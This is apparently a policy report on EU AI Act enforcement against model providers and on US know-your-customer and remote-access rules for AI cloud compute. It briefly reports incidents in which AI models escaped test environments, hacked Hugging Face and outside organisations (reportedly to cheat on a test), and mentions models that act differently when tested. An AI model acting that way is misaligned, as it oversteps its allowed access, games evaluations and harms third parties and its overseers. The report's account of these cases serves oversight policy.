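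The Office will normally begin with a request for information under Article 91. It can demand technical documentation, a summary of the training data or the results of safety tests. This power takes the Office the least effort to use because the company does most of the work, but the reliability of the answers depends on the quality of the company's own tests and its honesty about them.

If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so after a formal warning from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts. The Office may appoint outside specialists and demand access to the model through its source code or an API, which lets other software send the model questions. An evaluator can then check whether the model refuses dangerous requests, instead of relying on the company's description.

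Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. A recall would work for a model on the company's own servers but would be much less effective for one with published weights.

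The Commission can also settle a case by holding a formal dialogue with the provider and, if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, making the offer legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often promise to change their behaviour to end an investigation. A settlement could fix a problem years before a court case would, but a vague one would let the company escape the consequences.

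Fines under Article 101 back all these powers. They can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore an information request or refuse access to a model. At 1%, the same company would risk a fine of €200 million. But Article 101, as adopted in 2024, puts those failures under the 3% cap too. The 1% rate comes from Article 99, which covers companies that mislead national authorities. If the lower cap applied, a company hiding a serious breach might withhold information and accept the smaller fine.

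Unlike the FCC's fine against Kramer, a Commission fine is binding without a lawsuit by the government. A company that wants to overturn the fine has to go to the EU's courts.

### The first cases

The Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their stricter duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in Europe, had found the Office very cooperative until then and took the requests as a sign that the grace period was over.

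By then the Office had two serious incidents to look into. In July OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. The models used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), they did it to cheat on the test. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had also reached the internet during testing and gained access to the systems of three outside organisations.

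The Commission's language became sharper in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to "get their house in order" and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in October that the Office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. In November the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had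 affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers told reporters in October that this put the incidents outside the Commission's authority. The exemption is sensible, since developers should be able to look for dangerous behaviour in a laboratory without breaking the law each time they find some.

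The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. An escape that damages other organisations is also hard to describe as an event inside a laboratory. If one of the models was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, the case for the exemption would be even weaker. Cornelißen notes that the Commission declined in September to say which versions were available in the EU.

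Another difficulty is that the duties already applied when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, but the power to fine only took effect later, on 2 August. The Commission may therefore need to show a failure that continued after that date, such as poor risk assessment or weak security.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had not fined either company or restricted any of their models.

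A fine could take a long time. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. AI developers release several new models in that time, so a fine would probably concern a model that few people still used. Binding promises or an early order to improve security would do more to prevent the next escape.

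### Is the Office large enough?

In July 2026 Stan reported that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The gap is large, although the two figures measure slightly different things, because supervision also requires lawyers and investigators who never test a model. Christoph adds that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act had more staff and years of experience with competition cases, and that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models.

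The Commission has responded publicly by describing the help around the Office. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026), it pointed to the 60 independent experts on the Scientific Panel and to a new scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. The Commission also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model.

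This help is useful but only partly answers the criticism. One engineer inside a company can reveal a problem that outside testers would need months to find, so the whistleblower channel may be more useful than several extra officials. But the panel's experts are advisers with other jobs and cannot run a long series of tests on every important new model. The Office's first requests were also the part of its work that needs the fewest people. Evaluating a model that behaves differently when it detects a test would be far more demanding.

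In November 2026, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including figures for training compute and the results of safety tests.

The EU's legislators accepted part of the criticism. In recital 29 of the Omnibus (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's online legal database), they wrote that the Commission should give the Office adequate money and enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But recitals are not binding, and this one expressly leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations. The next seven-year budget starts in 2028.

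## The proposed US rule on foreign cloud customers

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large AI models. Cloud infrastructure providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, rent out computing power, storage and networks, a service known in US rules as "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS). Customers run their own software on the provider's machines, and the provider often knows little more about them than an email address and a means of payment.

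The proposal carried out orders from two presidents. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers for their attacks and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose customer checks, but the department was still asking for ideas in September 2021. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 then gave Commerce 90 days to propose that cloud companies report foreigners who trained powerful models, and 180 days to propose that they make foreign resellers of their services check customers too.

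### Who would check whom

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, defined a provider in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) as any American person or company that offered computing on which customers could run software of their choice. The definition covered free trials and American resellers, but not the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A foreign customer was any customer who was not a US person, and a foreign reseller was a foreigner who rented American cloud services to resell them.

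Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. The provider would first have collected every applicant's name, address, email address, telephone number, internet (IP) addresses, and means and source of payment. Americans would have had to give these details too, because the provider could not otherwise tell who was foreign. For a company applicant, the provider would also have needed the details of its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who had substantial control of it or owned at least 25%.

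The provider would then verify the foreign customers and owners well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were. BIS would let each company choose its own methods based on its risks, and would not require national identity numbers. The program would have to specify when the company would refuse, monitor or close an account it could not verify. Providers would keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used the account. Every year they would certify to Commerce that the program was up to date and state how often verification had failed.

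An American provider could deal only with foreign resellers that ran a similar program. If it received evidence that a reseller was not running one, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

A properly identified customer could still have rented servers unless Commerce used one of two "special measures". The first would have let it bar or restrict accounts for a particular foreigner with a pattern of using American cloud services for cyberattacks, or of supplying them to attackers. The second would have let it do the same for a whole country where many people did this. Commerce would first have had to investigate, consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business.

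A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification program if it followed security practices that deterred abuse. Violations carried civil or criminal penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. The act allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful offences.

BIS estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many companies resold cloud services. The low estimate is based on 25 affected companies and the high one on 1,837. The higher count includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, though BIS thought the rule would probably not affect most of them. The high estimate works out to about $93,000 per company a year. BIS had too little data to put a dollar value on the benefits.

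### What counted as a large AI model

The reporting duty applied only to large AI models that could help with or automate some part of a cyberattack, for example by finding software flaws, tricking people into giving up passwords or choosing targets. A model also had to meet technical conditions that Commerce would publish separately and update as the technology changed. BIS said these might include a minimum amount of training compute, but did not give a figure.

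Executive Order 14110 set an interim test for use until Commerce decided. People usually cite the test as 10^26 operations, but it also required the model to be trained on a cluster of machines in one data centre, joined by a fast network, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second.

The second condition makes a large difference. Suppose a foreign firm rents 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time:

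10,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 4 × 10^18 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

The firm therefore reaches the compute threshold in just under ten months. But an H100 has a theoretical maximum of roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly used for training, so the whole cluster's maximum is about 10^19. That is a tenth of what the second condition requires, so the firm's model would not have counted under the interim test. With 100,000 chips in one place, the firm would have met both conditions and finished in 29 days. A developer could thus have avoided meeting the test by training more slowly on fewer chips.

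### What the provider would know

Commerce could have dropped the cluster condition when it wrote its own conditions. If it had kept only the 10^26 threshold, the provider in this example would have had to work out whether its customer would exceed it.

The provider knows how many chips the customer has rented and for how long, so it can calculate an upper limit on the number of operations they performed. At their theoretical maximum, 10,000 H100s need about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations, so a shorter rental of that many chips cannot reach the threshold. If the rental is longer, the provider has to judge what the chips are doing. It usually cannot see the model or the data, but it can measure electricity use and network traffic, which differ between training one big model and answering millions of users' questions.

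Under the proposed rule, a provider would have "knowledge" if it was aware of a high probability that the customer was training such a model, and it could not escape the duty to report by deliberately avoiding the facts. A provider would clearly have this knowledge if a customer booked 10,000 connected chips for 290 days and asked for help with a training run. It would then have to report the training run to Commerce, along with the customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. BIS estimated that each report would take 20 minutes on average.

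The customer could hide the run by splitting it between two providers. It could train for 145 days with the first, save the half-trained model, and continue for 145 days with the second. Each provider would supply 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. The second might notice that the model was already partly trained, but could not tell how much compute had gone into it. Unless one of the providers learned of the whole plan, neither would file a report, and Commerce could not calculate the total.

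Banking has the same problem. American banks report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. Commerce could have banned splitting too, or it could have set the reporting threshold well below the level that worried it and combined the reports itself. The second option would have caught more training runs but also produced many reports about harmless customers.

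### The case for customer checks

In October 2023, shortly before Biden signed his order, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for using such checks on AI developers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that cloud companies identify customers who use very large amounts of compute, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, much as banks do with suspicious clients. A government that bans chip sales can only decide who gets a chip, but with rented chips it can also limit how much computing a customer gets and cut off access at any time.

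They also pointed to a gap in the export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but not the renting of access to them. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese developer that could not buy a chip could therefore legally use the same chip remotely from China.

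Commerce's proposal would have revealed this gap without closing it. The provider in the example would have reported its customer and kept serving it. Commerce could have used the special measures only where there was a link to cyberattacks, not just because a Chinese company was training a good chatbot. But the government had little idea how much computing power foreign developers were renting, and it needed to know before designing a sensible restriction. BIS noted that four companies dominated the market, so reports from a few firms could have covered most of it.

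Egan and Heim's plan was better targeted in one respect. They wanted a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers, whereas Commerce would have collected details from everybody who rented even a small server. Commerce had to include small customers because Trump's order was aimed at hackers, who may need only one small server.

### The objections

In the proposal, BIS answered objections from 21 comments on its September 2021 notice, submitted before anybody had suggested reports on AI training. Most commenters thought customer checks would be a burden, and some expected substantial costs. BIS responded by letting providers design their own programs and letting American resellers adopt their supplier's. Cost is hardly an issue for AI training. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the 290-day rental would bring in about $139 million, and the report would take 20 minutes. A small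 company that sells cheap servers to thousands of foreign customers had more reason to object.

Privacy was a concern because many customers live under the EU's strict data protection law. BIS replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. This was too optimistic, because European law lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation only if the obligation comes from the EU or a member state. Providers would have needed some other justification. The rule would also have ended anonymous accounts for Americans, although they were not its target.

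Some commenters feared that the special measures would drive foreign customers to clouds based outside the United States. This is convincing, since a company has good reason not to depend on a service that the US government could close to its entire country. An identity check alone is a much weaker reason to leave, especially for a developer who needs thousands of the best chips and has few other places to rent them.

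The most serious objection was that skilled hackers could get past the checks. A hacker can use a stolen identity, and a company with five equal shareholders has no one who meets the 25% ownership threshold. Providers would also have chosen their own methods, which risks empty checks like the one Lingo made when it accepted a customer's blanket promise before the fake Biden robocall. But even a false identity leaves payment records and IP addresses for investigators. Checks should also work better on AI developers than on hackers, because renting 10,000 chips is too large a purchase for a stolen credit card. A developer could still use a front company with real offices, real money and an owner who is hard to trace.

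### What became of the proposal

Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024 but never issued a final rule. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. That removed the 10^26 threshold and the instruction behind the AI training reports and reseller checks. He left his own Executive Order 13984 in place, so Commerce can still require providers to verify foreign customers. As of December 2026, Commerce does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal, which seems to be still pending but inactive. Both orders told Commerce only to propose rules, so neither required it to issue a final one.

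American cloud companies therefore have no general duty to verify who their foreign customers are, although sanctions law bars them from serving people and companies on government blacklists. In May 2025 BIS warned cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know a customer from China will use rented chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

### From customer checks to export controls

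Since then the US government has mostly tried to control remote access through the export rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026, Commerce brought back know-your-customer checks as a condition of licensed sales of certain advanced chips to China. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), require a Chinese buyer to screen its own users to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

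On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. According to Crowell & Moring's *House passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology, require licences for it and punish violations, as it already can for exports. The Senate has its own version, by Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS supports the idea but argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. On 30 July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress.

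In June two members of the House introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. As IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. The 2024 proposal would have required reports on large training runs.

Commerce acted without waiting for Congress. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that a company based in China needs a licence for advanced chips even when it buys them through a subsidiary in another country (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). Such a company could still rent chips in someone else's data centre, which BIS restricted with a rule that took effect on 19 November. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) presents it as highly unusual that the Treasury and the National Security Council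 wrote the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it starts serving such customers on that scale, and those that were doing so before the rule have until mid-February 2027 to get one. Recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt. The exemption may be hard to police, because a company can use the same chips to train a chatbot.

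According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The 10,000 chips in the example have about 13 times the limit. A group of 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

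The new limit is also harder to avoid than a compute threshold. It depends on how much computing power a data centre provides at one time, so a customer can't get around it by training for 145 days in one place and 145 in another. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A developer could still spread its chips over many unconnected sites, but it would struggle to train a single model on them. The supplier does not have to work out how large a model the customer is training. It does have to find out who ultimately owns the customer, and a front company can still deceive it.

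The rule covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad. It doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre in Virginia, since no chip leaves the country. Wiley Rein concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud rental but not abandoned it. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to identify that customer, and the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence to serve it.
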